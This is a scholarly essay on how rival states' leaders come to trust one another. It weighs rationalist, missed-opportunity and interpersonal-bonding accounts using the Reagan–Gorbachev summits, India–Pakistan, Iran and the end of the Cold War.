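Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, came closer to testing the second part of the sensibility. They surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, prompting respondents to think about one of several things that might ease their suspicions, including the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

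Results are somewhat better on questions that don't involve a military confrontation. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked 6,292 Americans about agreements with China or India on climate change and nuclear proliferation. Prompting them to take the other country's perspective modestly raised support for cooperation, but only among people with weak party loyalties.

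People may also try hard to see what frightens someone else and get it wrong. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) asked half of 839 Americans why they thought climate change or illegal immigration was dangerous, using nine kinds of possible harm. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Only those who already considered the issue dangerous guessed more accurately than chance. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions made no significant difference to accuracy. Her subjects faced no enemy and no deception, so a leader dealing with a rival has a harder task. A president who sees nothing dangerous about his own missiles is in much the same position as the subjects who didn't consider the issue dangerous.

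The survey respondents were ordinary citizens, and leaders might do better. But Kertzer's comparison of 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the public suggests that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. Leaders do have better information, though. The respondents had to imagine what the other side was thinking, while Reagan had reports from inside the KGB, even if those reports made Moscow sound more frightened than it was.

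## Are some leaders readier to trust than others?

President Carter and his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, drew opposite conclusions from the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) quotes Carter saying that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else since he took office. Vance thought the Soviets had acted mainly for defensive reasons and had no long-term ambitions beyond Afghanistan. Both men had access to the same intelligence, so the difference must have come partly from the men themselves.

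In Kydd's theory, one official can be readier to trust than another because the two can start with different estimates of a rival's motives. The theory does little to explain where those estimates come from. One possible explanation is that some people expect better of others in general.

### Strategic and generalised trust

In *Before Hegemony*, Rathbun (2011) takes two terms from the political scientist Eric Uslaner. Strategic trust, which Uslaner puts as "A trusts B to do X", depends on information that a particular partner has an interest in returning cooperation, so it is close to Hardin's encapsulated interest. Generalised trust, which he puts as "A trusts", is a belief that others are mostly trustworthy, and a person holds it before learning anything about the partner.

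Surveys usually measure generalised trust by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. Psychologists also ask people before an experimental game how they expect the others to play. Those who expect cooperation cooperate more, although all the players face the same payoffs and know nothing about each other. They do so even in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. People low in generalised trust sometimes defect even when mutual cooperation would be best for both.

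According to Rathbun, generalised trusters forgive some early defections in the hope of coaxing a partner into cooperating, but they aren't simply gullible and stop forgiving if the partner keeps cheating. After playing with someone, they are also better than distrustful people at judging what that person is like.

In the reassurance model, a disposition of this kind would raise or lower the starting estimate. Suppose one leader puts the chance that the rival is security-seeking at 30 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. Both see the gesture from the earlier example, which 20 per cent of greedy states would copy. The first leader's estimate rises to 68 per cent, as before, and he cooperates. The second leader's rises to only 36 per cent, below the 45 per cent threshold, so he does not. A second, equally informative gesture would raise his estimate to 74 per cent, so on this reasoning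 a distrustful disposition delays cooperation but does not rule it out.

### Finding a disposition in the archives

Because Rathbun could not survey historical figures such as Woodrow Wilson, he searched speeches, diaries and memoirs for what American politicians believed about other people. He also looked for four fears about international commitments: that partners would exploit the United States, drag it into their wars, abandon it, or leave it to pay for their defence. A generally distrustful politician should have all four fears, while one who judged each danger on the facts might fear one and dismiss the rest. Finally, he used voting records on domestic questions, because psychologists have linked conservative views to a belief that the world is dangerous.

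Rathbun admits that none of these measures is ideal alone and relies on their agreement. But party loyalty might also make them agree. A Republican senator who opposed Wilson's plans mainly because Wilson was a Democrat could have voiced all four fears and had a conservative voting record. To address this, he looks at liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats, who should break with their parties if disposition matters.

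Rathbun's main cases are American decisions about the League of Nations and the United Nations. Wilson wanted League members to protect one another against attack and to submit their disputes to outside settlement. He accepted that the United States would sometimes lose and promised it would "take our medicine". He also wanted membership open to every country, although a government worried about cheating would normally prefer a small club whose members it could watch. Rathbun concludes that Wilson expected good faith from other countries in general.

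This argument applies only partly to rivals. Leaders who promise to defend unknown victims in future wars can't know every partner in detail, so they have to rely on a general belief about others. But a rival is a single country that intelligence agencies study constantly. By 1985 American officials had four decades of evidence about Soviet conduct, so their general opinion of human nature should have counted for much less. Rathbun himself notes that generalised trust can exist alongside distrust of a particular country. Generalised trust would probably matter most when evidence about the rival is thin or ambiguous, such as just after a new leader takes power.

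### The hardliner who made peace

Ronald Reagan is an obvious difficulty for the idea that some leaders are readier to trust than others. His domestic politics would place him among the least trusting of the Cold War presidents, yet he came to call Gorbachev a friend. One possible explanation is that Reagan was a trusting man who happened to dislike communism. People who knew him recalled that when he liked and trusted someone, he was readier to believe in that person's policies. This explanation may be right, but it needs evidence from before 1985, because it would be circular to classify Reagan as trusting on the grounds that he trusted Gorbachev.

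A different argument is that hawks, leaders who favour confrontation, find it easier than doves to make peace. Voters know less than their leaders about whether a rival is ready for a settlement. When a dove proposes one, they can't tell whether the rival is ready or the dove would have proposed it anyway. A hawk's proposal is more convincing because it goes against his inclinations. It may also win him votes by making him look moderate.

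Suppose conditions favour peace half the time. A dove seeks peace in all of the favourable cases and 80 per cent of the others, while a hawk seeks it in half of the favourable cases and 5 per cent of the others. A voter who sees the dove negotiating should think there is a 56 per cent chance that conditions are favourable, compared with 91 per cent for the hawk. If voters insist on being at least 60 per cent sure, only the hawk can get an agreement approved, though he misses half of the favourable cases because he doesn't try.

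Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) that, because of this trade-off, the advantage depends on the political system. Hawks do better where leaders face elections, because credibility with voters matters most there. An unelected dove can act on his wish for peace without having to persuade the public. In the example, he could pursue every favourable opportunity, but he would also pursue many bad ones.

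Goldfien tests this on Reagan and Gorbachev and on Begin and Sadat, two pairs in which an elected hawk dealt with an unelected dove. Public approval of Carter's Soviet policy had fallen as he sought cooperation, but approval of Reagan's rose when he did the same. Gorbachev valued Reagan's standing at home. Richard Nixon visited Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer president, and Gorbachev apparently needed little persuading. After Reagan died, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important attribute had been the trust of the American people.

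The polls are less decisive than they look, because Reagan had a more appealing partner than Carter did. By December 1987 twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably, so Carter might have done better with him too. Both of Goldfien's cases also ended in success, so they can't show how often other pairings fail. Mao Zedong is hard to describe as a dove, yet he improved relations with Nixon and told him he preferred dealing with rightists. Goldfien's claim allows for such exceptions because it is about likelihood.

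Unelected leaders can also face other kinds of punishment. Goldfien argues that senior officials in an autocracy know enough about foreign affairs that a hawk has no special advantage in convincing them. But these officials may understand the facts and still hate the policy. Soldiers opposed to the peace with Israel were among those who killed Sadat in 1981, and Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991.

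Even if the hawk's advantage is real, it better explains why Americans accepted Reagan's change of mind than why it happened, because a hawk's reputation can help him win support for an agreement only once he wants one.

### Do distrustful people discount reassurance?

The two leaders in the earlier example disagreed about the rival but agreed about how much the gesture proved. Real people may also disagree about how much a gesture proves. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied how people interpret costly signals by combining two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

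The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals pushed Americans further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, a tendency to accept evidence that suits one's wider beliefs and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. If so, a government that wants to reassure a rival would need to know who is receiving the signal as well as how costly it is.

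Two leaders' beliefs can diverge somewhat even if neither is biased. The gap between the two leaders above grows from 20 percentage points to 32 after the first gesture, although both apply Bayes' rule correctly. It then shrinks to 18 points after a second gesture and 5 after a third. Motivated scepticism is more serious because it can keep their beliefs apart for much longer. If the distrustful leader thinks that 80 per cent of greedy states would copy each gesture, he needs nine gestures instead of two to pass the 45 per cent threshold.

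He might be right about the 80 per cent, just as some of the discounting that Larson describes was reasonable. The Iran agreement also divided Americans by party, so distrust of Iran may be hard to separate from distrust of President Barack Obama, who negotiated it. Still, the experiments offer a plausible reason why the same concessions may satisfy one official but not another.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

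People can also disagree because they look at different evidence. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. She compared three kinds of evidence that observers might use to judge a rival's intentions: its military strength, actions it took that required sacrifice, and whatever the observer found vivid or personally convincing.

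American intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions mostly by military strength. In the late 1970s the CIA thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic and the military agencies thought it was expansionist, but they all reasoned from Soviet forces and the balance of power. The agencies that thought the Soviet Union was stronger also expected it to be more aggressive. In their joint estimates from 1985 to 1987, they explained Gorbachev's conciliatory policy as an effort to reduce American competition while preserving Soviet power.

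Yarhi-Milo thinks agencies do this because counting weapons is the expertise they have built up over years. But presidents and defence officials may have asked them for counts, in which case the estimates may understate how much individual analysts thought about Soviet conduct. Either way, the agencies were slow to detect change this way. American officials did not see a real shift in the military balance until late 1989, more than a year after Reagan had said that his "evil empire" belonged to another era.

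Carter, Reagan and their advisers seldom cited the Soviet arsenal when judging intentions. They looked at conduct, but didn't judge it only by how much the Soviets sacrificed. Reagan had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and in late 1987 he was impressed that some were getting exit permits, even though Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. He was also satisfied by a private promise to stop sending arms to Nicaragua, though in Kydd's model such a promise should have counted for almost nothing.

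The Princeton Alumni Weekly article *Keren Yarhi-Milo* reports her view that leaders rely heavily on meetings with their counterparts and often ignore their own experts. This can be a mistake, since a greedy leader may be charming, but it can also let a leader notice a change that weapons counts would miss.

### When the same leader changes his mind

The table follows Yarhi-Milo's account of six American officials. An "opportunistic" state wants gains but takes them only when it expects to lose little by doing so, while an "expansionist" state actively pursues them.

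| Official | Early view of Soviet aims | Later view | Main evidence the official cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carter** | Opportunistic at worst | Expansionist by January 1980 | Invasion of Afghanistan |
| **Vance** | Opportunistic at worst | Still opportunistic | Saw the invasion as an aberration |
| **Brzezinski** | Sceptical but hopeful | Expansionist by early 1979 | Soviet interventions in Africa |
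| **Reagan** | Expansionist | Much more favourable by mid-1988 | Missile treaty, withdrawal from Afghanistan, reforms, meetings |
| **Shultz** | Hostile, but not seeking world domination | Much more favourable by mid-1988 | Withdrawal from Afghanistan, reforms |
| **Weinberger** | Expansionist | Unchanged | Dismissed Soviet concessions |

Carter began his presidency more trusting of Moscow than Reagan did, roughly as their politics would suggest. But Carter left office convinced that Moscow was bent on expansion, while Reagan left on friendly terms with its leader. A stable disposition can't explain either change by itself, because it was the same before and after. In both cases, Soviet conduct had also changed a great deal.

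Disposition better explains why colleagues reacted differently to the same event. Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, entered office with a more negative view of the Soviet Union than Vance, and he was quicker to see a grand design in its African interventions. But his view of one country doesn't show that he was less trusting of people or governments in general, so the example supports the importance of prior beliefs more clearly than it supports Rathbun's theory.

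Yarhi-Milo concedes that her approach can't predict when an official will change his mind, only who is more likely to. Even that is hard in Reagan's case, because at the start of his second term his views were closer to those of Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary, than to Shultz's, yet he changed his mind as Shultz did. Weinberger left office in November 1987, before the withdrawal from Afghanistan, but in 1990 he still maintained that neither the withdrawal nor the missile treaty proved that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims.

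Weinberger had also spent much less time with Soviet leaders, while Reagan held long private talks with Gorbachev at four summits. Personal contact may explain why the two men came to differ despite similar starting views. But it did not always lead to lasting trust. After meeting Brezhnev in Vienna in June 1979, Carter told Congress that they had gained "a better sense of each other as leaders and as men". When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan six months later, he took Brezhnev's excuses as an insult to his intelligence.

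## Can two leaders build trust that goes beyond calculation?

Reagan had even greater faith in personal meetings than Carter. In the exchange published by Jervis and colleagues, Nicholas Wheeler quotes Reagan's memoir on his hunch that he could calm a Soviet leader's fears if he got him alone in a room. Wheeler's theory is meant to explain when such a hunch might be right.

### From suspicion to suspension

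In Wheeler's theory, bonding has two preconditions. Each leader needs security dilemma sensibility, which means he at least considers whether the other is acting from fear. The two must then meet in person, because each needs what Wheeler calls an "index of trustworthiness". Jervis had used "index" for a statement or action that observers believe because they think it is inseparable from the actor's real intentions or abilities. A meeting may provide such an index because a liar may find it harder to control his face and voice for two hours than to write a friendly letter.

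Each leader can then also come to see the other as a human being and to regard their interests as compatible, to the point of caring about the other's security as well as his own. At the last stage, which Wheeler calls suspension, they stop calculating the risk of betrayal, although either could still betray the other.

Wheeler also reverses the rationalist order. In Kydd's account, a government sees a costly gesture, infers good motives and then trusts. Wheeler argues that leaders need to trust each other first, because the person receiving a gesture decides whether it looks costly. Keren Yarhi-Milo, the other reviewer in the exchange, suspected that this argument was circular, since leaders seem to need evidence of trustworthiness before they can bond and a bond before they can interpret the evidence. Wheeler answered that he meant two kinds of evidence. Cues that leaders pick up in person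 help to create the bond, which then helps them interpret acts of state, such as Sadat's journey to Jerusalem.

This claim is much stronger than saying that meetings are informative. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that his rival is security-seeking, and that 80 per cent of security-seeking leaders and 60 per cent of greedy ones would seem sincere in person. A good meeting raises his estimate to 36 per cent. A gesture that only 20 per cent of greedy states would copy then raises it to 74 per cent. If the gesture comes first, he still ends at 74 per cent, because the order of evidence makes no difference under Bayes' rule. Kydd could accept that meetings inform leaders in this way.

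Wheeler's argument requires the meeting to change how a leader interprets the gesture. If the leader had learned little from it because almost any greedy state would seem likely to make it, the meeting would have to convince the leader that few greedy states would do so. The best evidence for Wheeler would therefore be a leader who interpreted much the same conduct differently before and after a meeting.

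### What leaders learn face to face

Many scholars dismiss what leaders tell each other in private as "cheap talk" because both sides have reasons to lie. In *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, the political scientist Marcus Holmes (2013) argues that meeting in person is itself a way of signalling intentions. He draws on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that some scientists think help us simulate what another person is doing or feeling. In a later book, Holmes (2018) challenges offensive realists' assumption that other people's intentions are fundamentally inaccessible.

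Neville Chamberlain is the obvious counterexample, because he met Hitler in 1938 and came away believing him. Carina van de Wetering, in her review *Trusting enemies*, argues that Wheeler passes over this case too quickly. She mentions two explanations from earlier research. Chamberlain may have judged Hitler sincere, or he may have picked up Hitler's emotions without drawing the right conclusion from them. The second explanation fits Holmes's argument better, but it still means that a leader can receive good evidence in person and misjudge his rival. Wheeler grants that the neuroscience is at an early stage.

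Leaders can also understand each other well without forming a bond. Holmes and Wheeler (2019), in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, discuss the 1961 Vienna summit, after which Kennedy said that Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me". They think Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba partly because he had dominated Kennedy.

One explanation of why some meetings go well uses four conditions from the sociologist Randall Collins: the two people are in the same place, outsiders are kept away, both attend to the same thing, and they share a mood. The first three are easy enough to check. A shared mood is so close to the "personal chemistry" it is meant to explain that it may not explain much.

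### Four summits, 1985–1988

Reagan and Gorbachev began their first private meeting at Geneva, on 19 November 1985, by talking about trust. According to the White House's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Geneva* (1985), Reagan said that countries arm because they mistrust each other, and proposed dealing with the suspicions first. Gorbachev said that his country was not playing a "two-faced game" and that he didn't wake up each day wondering where to arrange a revolution. He then passed on a warning from Soviet scientists that a major earthquake was likely in California or Nevada within three years. The warning was considerate, but a greedy leader could have given it just as easily.

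That afternoon they walked to a pool house by the lake and talked in front of a fire. Wheeler traces their bond to this conversation. Reagan's diary, published by the Reagan Foundation (1985), makes it sound more like an argument. They spent about two hours on Reagan's planned missile shield, and he wrote, "He's adamant but so am I." Reagan was pleased that Gorbachev had agreed to further summits in both countries, which American officials had wanted beforehand.

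Hunt and Reynolds's *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988* contains better signs of warmth. Reagan told his chief of staff that evening, "You could almost get to like the guy", and Gorbachev later recalled a "spark of electric mutual trust". But Gorbachev also complained after the summit that Reagan had been facile and intransigent, and Reagan used the personal relationship as a tool. In January 1986, Gorbachev gave Reagan only a day's notice before announcing a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. To convey his displeasure without stating it, Reagan stopped writing to him by hand.

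At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted the United States to confine its work on space weapons to laboratories for at least ten years. Reagan refused, but promised to share the missile shield with the Soviet Union. That promise might have satisfied Gorbachev if he had stopped calculating, but he replied that the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines. His briefing papers had warned that deep cuts without the laboratory limit would help the United States gain a decisive military advantage.

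In the last session each man asked the other to consider his position at home. Gorbachev said people would call him a dummy if he gave way, and Reagan said the American right was already "kicking his brains out". They were speaking frankly as fellow politicians but also bargaining, since each was explaining why the other should concede.

Gorbachev went home without an agreement, but he thought more highly of Reagan than before. Wheeler and colleagues report that he told Anatoly Dobrynin that Reagan was capable of "great decisions". Chernyaev noticed that Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan to his inner circle the way he once had. Earlier in 1986 Gorbachev had been disappointed in Reagan himself, but now he blamed much of the American obstruction on the hawks in Washington.

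This is close to the evidence Wheeler needs, because Gorbachev was interpreting a familiar kind of American refusal in a new way. Kydd could reply that Gorbachev had simply learned something about Reagan's aims. Reagan had seriously discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, which a president bent on superiority would have been much less likely to do.

Gorbachev still calculated, however. On 30 October the Politburo agreed to accept testing of the shield anywhere except in space, but decided to hide this until the Americans defined "laboratory". Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, never revealed the concession. In February 1987 another adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, urged Gorbachev to separate the missile treaty from the dispute over the shield. Yakovlev thought the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in Congress had created an opening, and that insisting on a package deal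 let Washington prolong the deadlock. Gorbachev took this advice on 26 February. Wheeler and colleagues count the resulting offer as an act of trust, but Yakovlev's reasons for it were tactical.

Wheeler can answer that Gorbachev trusted Reagan's intentions but doubted Reagan's control over the US government. That seems plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because Wheeler could then explain almost any Soviet precaution as directed at someone other than Reagan.

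Reagan and Gorbachev were using first names by the Washington summit in December 1987, although their officials had already negotiated the treaty they signed there. Gorbachev told the Politburo that year how much the "human factor" meant in international politics. He was speaking privately, and some of his colleagues favoured confronting the United States, so the remark is better evidence than a public toast.

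Wheeler and colleagues cite Reagan's memoir, in which he recalled a chemistry with Gorbachev that produced "something very close to a friendship". But he wrote this after leaving office, and friends can still weigh each other's reliability. In May 1987, Reagan had assured the conservative writer William Buckley that he still believed he was dealing with an evil empire. He may have been soothing an old friend, or he may have trusted Gorbachev but not the Soviet state.

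In Red Square in spring 1988, Reagan said he had been talking about "another time, another era" when he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Gorbachev had asked him through a back channel in March to make such a statement. The two leaders made little progress on long-range weapons at the Moscow summit, partly because the US Navy refused to give up its sea-launched cruise missiles.

Some of Reagan's officials thought his rapport with Gorbachev was real enough to be dangerous. Before the Moscow summit, National Security Council staff listed tricks for "deflecting the momentum of conversation" because they did not want a repeat of the Reykjavik summit. Their worry is decent evidence that meeting Gorbachev made Reagan more willing to make a deal, but it doesn't show that either leader had stopped weighing the risks.

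### India and Pakistan, the United States and Iran

Wheeler's second case begins with the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, and his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, whose countries both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. They did not bond at their first two formal meetings. Wheeler thinks they did at the third, a private lunch during the United Nations General Assembly that September. In February 1999 Vajpayee travelled to Lahore by bus and the two men began a peace process. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, wrecked it by attacking India at Kargil, in Kashmir.

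The two prime ministers had the same personalities at all three meetings, which supports Wheeler's view that the encounter itself matters. But trusting Sharif gave Vajpayee little protection if Sharif could not restrain his army, a problem Wheeler calls capacity vulnerability.

In the third case, Barack Obama reached out to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2009. They never met, and no bond formed. This fits the theory but only weakly supports it, because the two men had many other reasons to distrust each other.

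The later nuclear negotiations with Iran are more informative. John Kerry said that he and the Iranian foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, ended every meeting laughing and smiling, even after heated arguments. Wheeler thinks personal trust helped make the 2015 deal possible, though it was not enough by itself. Kerry also insisted that nothing in the deal depended on trust. He may have been right about the text, but he may still have needed some trust in Zarif to negotiate it.

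### Peace without warmth, and warmth without peace

Janice Stein thinks Wheeler's theory demands too much of two leaders. They have to recognise the security dilemma, meet, see each other as human, bond, and rethink their identities and interests. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before it, the whole sequence would occur only about 17 per cent of the time. Stein concludes that the theory may be elegant but "largely irrelevant".

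Wheeler replies that a partial bond can exist alongside calculation, as it did between Bush and Gorbachev. This extends his theory to many more leaders but also brings it closer to Kydd's, in which leaders can like each other and still weigh the risks.

Sadat and Begin are a harder problem for Wheeler. Stein argues that Sadat's visit to Jerusalem changed Israeli leaders' calculations, so that returning the Sinai in exchange for recognition and a permanent agreement became a serious option for the first time. She wrote that by 2019 the two countries were actively working together on shared security problems. Wheeler replies that Begin himself misread the visit. This may save his claim about how leaders come to read signals accurately, but Begin signed the treaty anyway. Two leaders can evidently make a lasting peace without a bond if the terms suit both and a mediator helps.

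Stein's opposite example is Donald Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. At their first summit, in Singapore in June 2018, Trump claimed "a very special bond", and he told an interviewer that he trusted Kim. South Korean officials said that Kim professed unwavering trust in Trump. Trump cancelled military exercises with South Korea, which he, much like North Korea, called "very provocative". Their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement, and that May North Korea fired short-range missiles. Trump said he did not consider this a breach of trust.

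Wheeler thought it was too early to tell whether the bond was real, because nobody outside the two governments could check the public compliments against private papers. He and Holmes had already suggested that one or both leaders might be "fake bonding". A leader who fakes warmth towards a sincere partner may win concessions from him. If both are faking and know it, neither gains an advantage, though the pretended bond might eventually become real.

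Wheeler's caution is fair, but a president deciding whether to rely on a counterpart's warmth can't wait for the archives to open. North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022, after Trump had left office, so the tests don't settle how Kim had felt about him either.

### Two people or two states?

Yarhi-Milo's main objection is that Wheeler does not show how trust spreads from two leaders to the officials, soldiers and citizens around them. Even Reagan's own vice-president did not fully share his bond with Gorbachev. Wheeler accepts that this problem remains unsolved. He points to France and West Germany, whose leaders became close in the 1960s and signed a friendship treaty, after which trust spread to the public and became a habit. But the two countries were already allies by then.

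In another review titled *Trusting enemies*, Geoffrey Hosking supports much of Wheeler's argument but suggests giving more weight to other officials' background work. George Shultz and Shevardnadze did much of that work between the Reagan–Gorbachev summits and had developed their own rapport.

In *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, Ku and Mitzen (2022) start with states instead of leaders. Everyone at a summit takes for granted that a leader's signature commits the country and that the country will outlast the leader. Ku and Mitzen call this background confidence "system trust". People rarely notice it, just as they rarely wonder whether a banknote is worth anything. Without it, a bond between Reagan and Gorbachev would have produced only personal favours, which their successors would have had little reason to honour.

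Ku and Mitzen therefore read Geneva as a public performance by two states. William Henkel, who led the American advance team, had thought beforehand of having a fire in the pool house. Gorbachev took his cues from Reagan in front of the cameras, and by the end he was sitting with one leg crossed over the other, as Reagan did. Wheeler credits the understanding between the two men for their joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ku and Mitzen emphasise that the statement was a formal public commitment, which made relations depend less on how the two men got on. They also cite polls in which fewer Americans expected a nuclear war as the summits went on.

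The polls are weak evidence, because any visible improvement in relations would probably have reassured people. The conversation by the fire could have been sincere even though the fire was planned. System trust can't explain why relations improved after 1985, since both governments presumably had as much of it in 1983. Ku and Mitzen don't claim that it can. They use it to explain why a change between two leaders could have lasting effects on their countries, and leave explaining the change itself to scholars such as Wheeler.

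This answers only part of Yarhi-Milo's objection. Institutions may get officials to carry out a treaty their president has signed, but they can't make those officials trust the other side. Caspar Weinberger still distrusted Moscow in 1990, and Pakistan's army did not even let the prime minister's peace process continue.

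## Which account best explains the end of the Cold War?

When George H. W. Bush succeeded Ronald Reagan in January 1989, he inherited Reagan's treaties and intelligence files, but not his friendship with Gorbachev. Bush had been vice-president for eight years and had seen much the same evidence about the Soviet Union. The three accounts of trust therefore differ on what he should have believed on his first day. They also differ on the preceding years, when American officials saw the same Soviet concessions but changed their minds at different times.

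| | What should change American beliefs | Whose beliefs should change first | What a new president should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rationalist** | Soviet actions that a greedy state would have avoided | Officials who began least suspicious | Keep most of his predecessor's trust, since the evidence is the same |
| **Missed-opportunity** | A long and consistent run of concessions, because officials explain away the early ones | Officials with the least hostile image of Moscow | Start discounting again if he is more suspicious, and lose time |
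| **Interpersonal** | Meetings with Gorbachev that went well | Officials who spent the most time with him or his ministers | Start almost afresh, and change after meetings of his own |

Kydd, Larson and Wheeler did not make these forecasts. The first two rows are also harder to tell apart than they look. A slow change of mind fits Kydd's account if officials began with deep suspicion or if the early concessions gave up little, and Larson's if officials dismissed concessions that should have persuaded them.

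### Soviet concessions, 1985–1989

Gorbachev began by halting nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bomb. He kept the moratorium going until February 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Reagan administration called the moratorium propaganda, since the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could start again at any time. That was a fair reason to discount the gesture but not to ignore it, because a state bent on superiority would have been reluctant to idle its weapons designers for a year and a half.

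Changes at home came next. In December 1986 Gorbachev let Andrei Sakharov, the hydrogen bomb designer who had become the country's best-known dissident, return from internal exile. About 140 political prisoners went free in February 1987. Under *glasnost* (openness), censors released a film attacking Stalin and newspapers began to print criticism of the system. Under *perestroika* (restructuring), new laws allowed some private business in 1986 and co-operatives in 1988. A Communist Party conference in summer 1988 approved contested elections and more independent courts, and that September Gorbachev removed several conservatives from high office. Voters elected a new national congress in March 1989, and some senior party officials lost.

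In February 1988 Gorbachev announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. The withdrawal began on 15 May, when about 100,000 troops were there, and ended on 15 February 1989.

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would also give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft in Europe. As part of the plan, it would pull 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks out of East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Bowen notes that the cuts were 20 per cent larger than the most the West had demanded in the long-running talks on forces in Europe. The military and much of the Politburo opposed unilateral cuts, so Gorbachev had won their consent to the general plan without telling them the figures.

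Gorbachev then let Eastern Europe go. Poland held partly free elections in June 1989 and had a non-communist prime minister by the end of August. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Soviet troops stationed across the region did nothing to stop any of this. Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta on 2 and 3 December. *The Christmas Gift That Keeps Giving* (American Diplomacy, 2024), a first-hand account, reports that they announced that the Cold War was over and that the Soviet Union would not intervene to prevent political change in Eastern Europe. The United States promised not to "take advantage" of Soviet restraint, and Bush repeated these commitments in a letter his ambassador delivered in Moscow.

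A greedy state would have lost more by letting the governments of Eastern Europe fall than by making any of the earlier concessions. It could have resumed nuclear tests in a few weeks and rebuilt its tank divisions in a few years, but it could have restored those governments only by invading.

### When American officials changed their minds

George Shultz was the first senior US official to change his mind about the Soviet Union. In his memoirs he wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed "some of Gorbachev's most severe skeptics". In 1987 he reported from Moscow that the Soviet Union was changing. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs and then became ambassador in Moscow, thought that Shultz's counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, had done most to persuade him. Shevardnadze had always been more courteous about human rights than his predecessor, Andrei Gromyko, but by 1987 he was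 trying to change the system instead of arranging an occasional exit visa. On this account, the personal relationship mattered a good deal, but Shultz was responding to Shevardnadze's actions as well as his courtesy.

Reagan's change is harder to date. A few days before he took back the phrase "evil empire" in May 1988, Gorbachev's party published its proposals for the summer conference. Matlock was "electrified" by them and told Reagan that the Soviet Union would never be the same. But Soviet troops had also begun to leave Afghanistan that month, the Senate had just approved the INF Treaty, and Reagan was on his fourth summit. Any of the three accounts could explain his change.

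Officials further from the summits changed their views later. In April 1988 a White House directive for the Moscow summit warned against "exaggerated expectations" about relations with the Soviets. An intelligence estimate dated 1 December 1988 found that Gorbachev's reforms had not yet changed the basic elements of Soviet defence policy. Gorbachev announced his troop cuts six days later. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, then told a Senate committee that anyone who had predicted a cut of 500,000 a week earlier would have been called crazy. His analysts had struggled to get a hearing even for a predicted cut of 50,000 or 60,000.

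One senior CIA analyst later placed the turning point in the second half of 1988, after the party conference and the September dismissals. Until then, he said, a sceptic could argue that the Soviet Union would eventually return to a Brezhnev-style system.

The order in which people changed their minds broadly fits the interpersonal account, because the analysts, unlike Shultz and Reagan, had spent almost no time with Soviet leaders. It fits Kydd's account less well, since Caspar Weinberger began about as suspicious as Reagan and never changed his mind. But officials' jobs may explain part of the pattern. Shultz was responsible for negotiating with Moscow and Weinberger for preparing to fight it, so each had reasons to look for different evidence.

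### Foreign policy or domestic reform?

Kydd's 2005 book treats the INF Treaty of December 1987 as the first important costly signal. But the earlier argument that domestic reform can build trust where arms control is too risky implies that American beliefs should have begun to shift before then, and apparently they did. By April 1986, officials in Washington were already debating whether the Soviets were really changing. When Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev in late 1987, reporters noticed that she emphasized his reforms almost as much as the superpower talks. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote in 1988 that the reforms had "undeniably improved the overall climate" for relations with Moscow.

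Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, tested the competing explanations more systematically. He compared the dates when leading members of the Reagan and Bush administrations revised their view of the Soviet threat with the dates of changes in Soviet power, foreign policy, and domestic ideology and institutions. Their beliefs should have followed the decline in Soviet power if realists are right, or Soviet foreign policy gestures if those are the source of trust. Haas found that American leaders' belief that the Cold War was ending corresponded most closely with Soviet domestic change. They reached it once they thought that Gorbachev was committed to core liberal values and that liberal institutions would probably protect those values.

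The finding counts against explanations based on power alone. It does less damage to Kydd's account than Haas's categories suggest, because Haas treats costly signals as a matter of foreign policy, while in Kydd's model a domestic reform can be a costly signal too. A leader planning to expand abroad would presumably not want a free press and an elected congress questioning the army's purpose. On that reading, Haas's evidence challenges Kydd's choice of turning point but not his mechanism.

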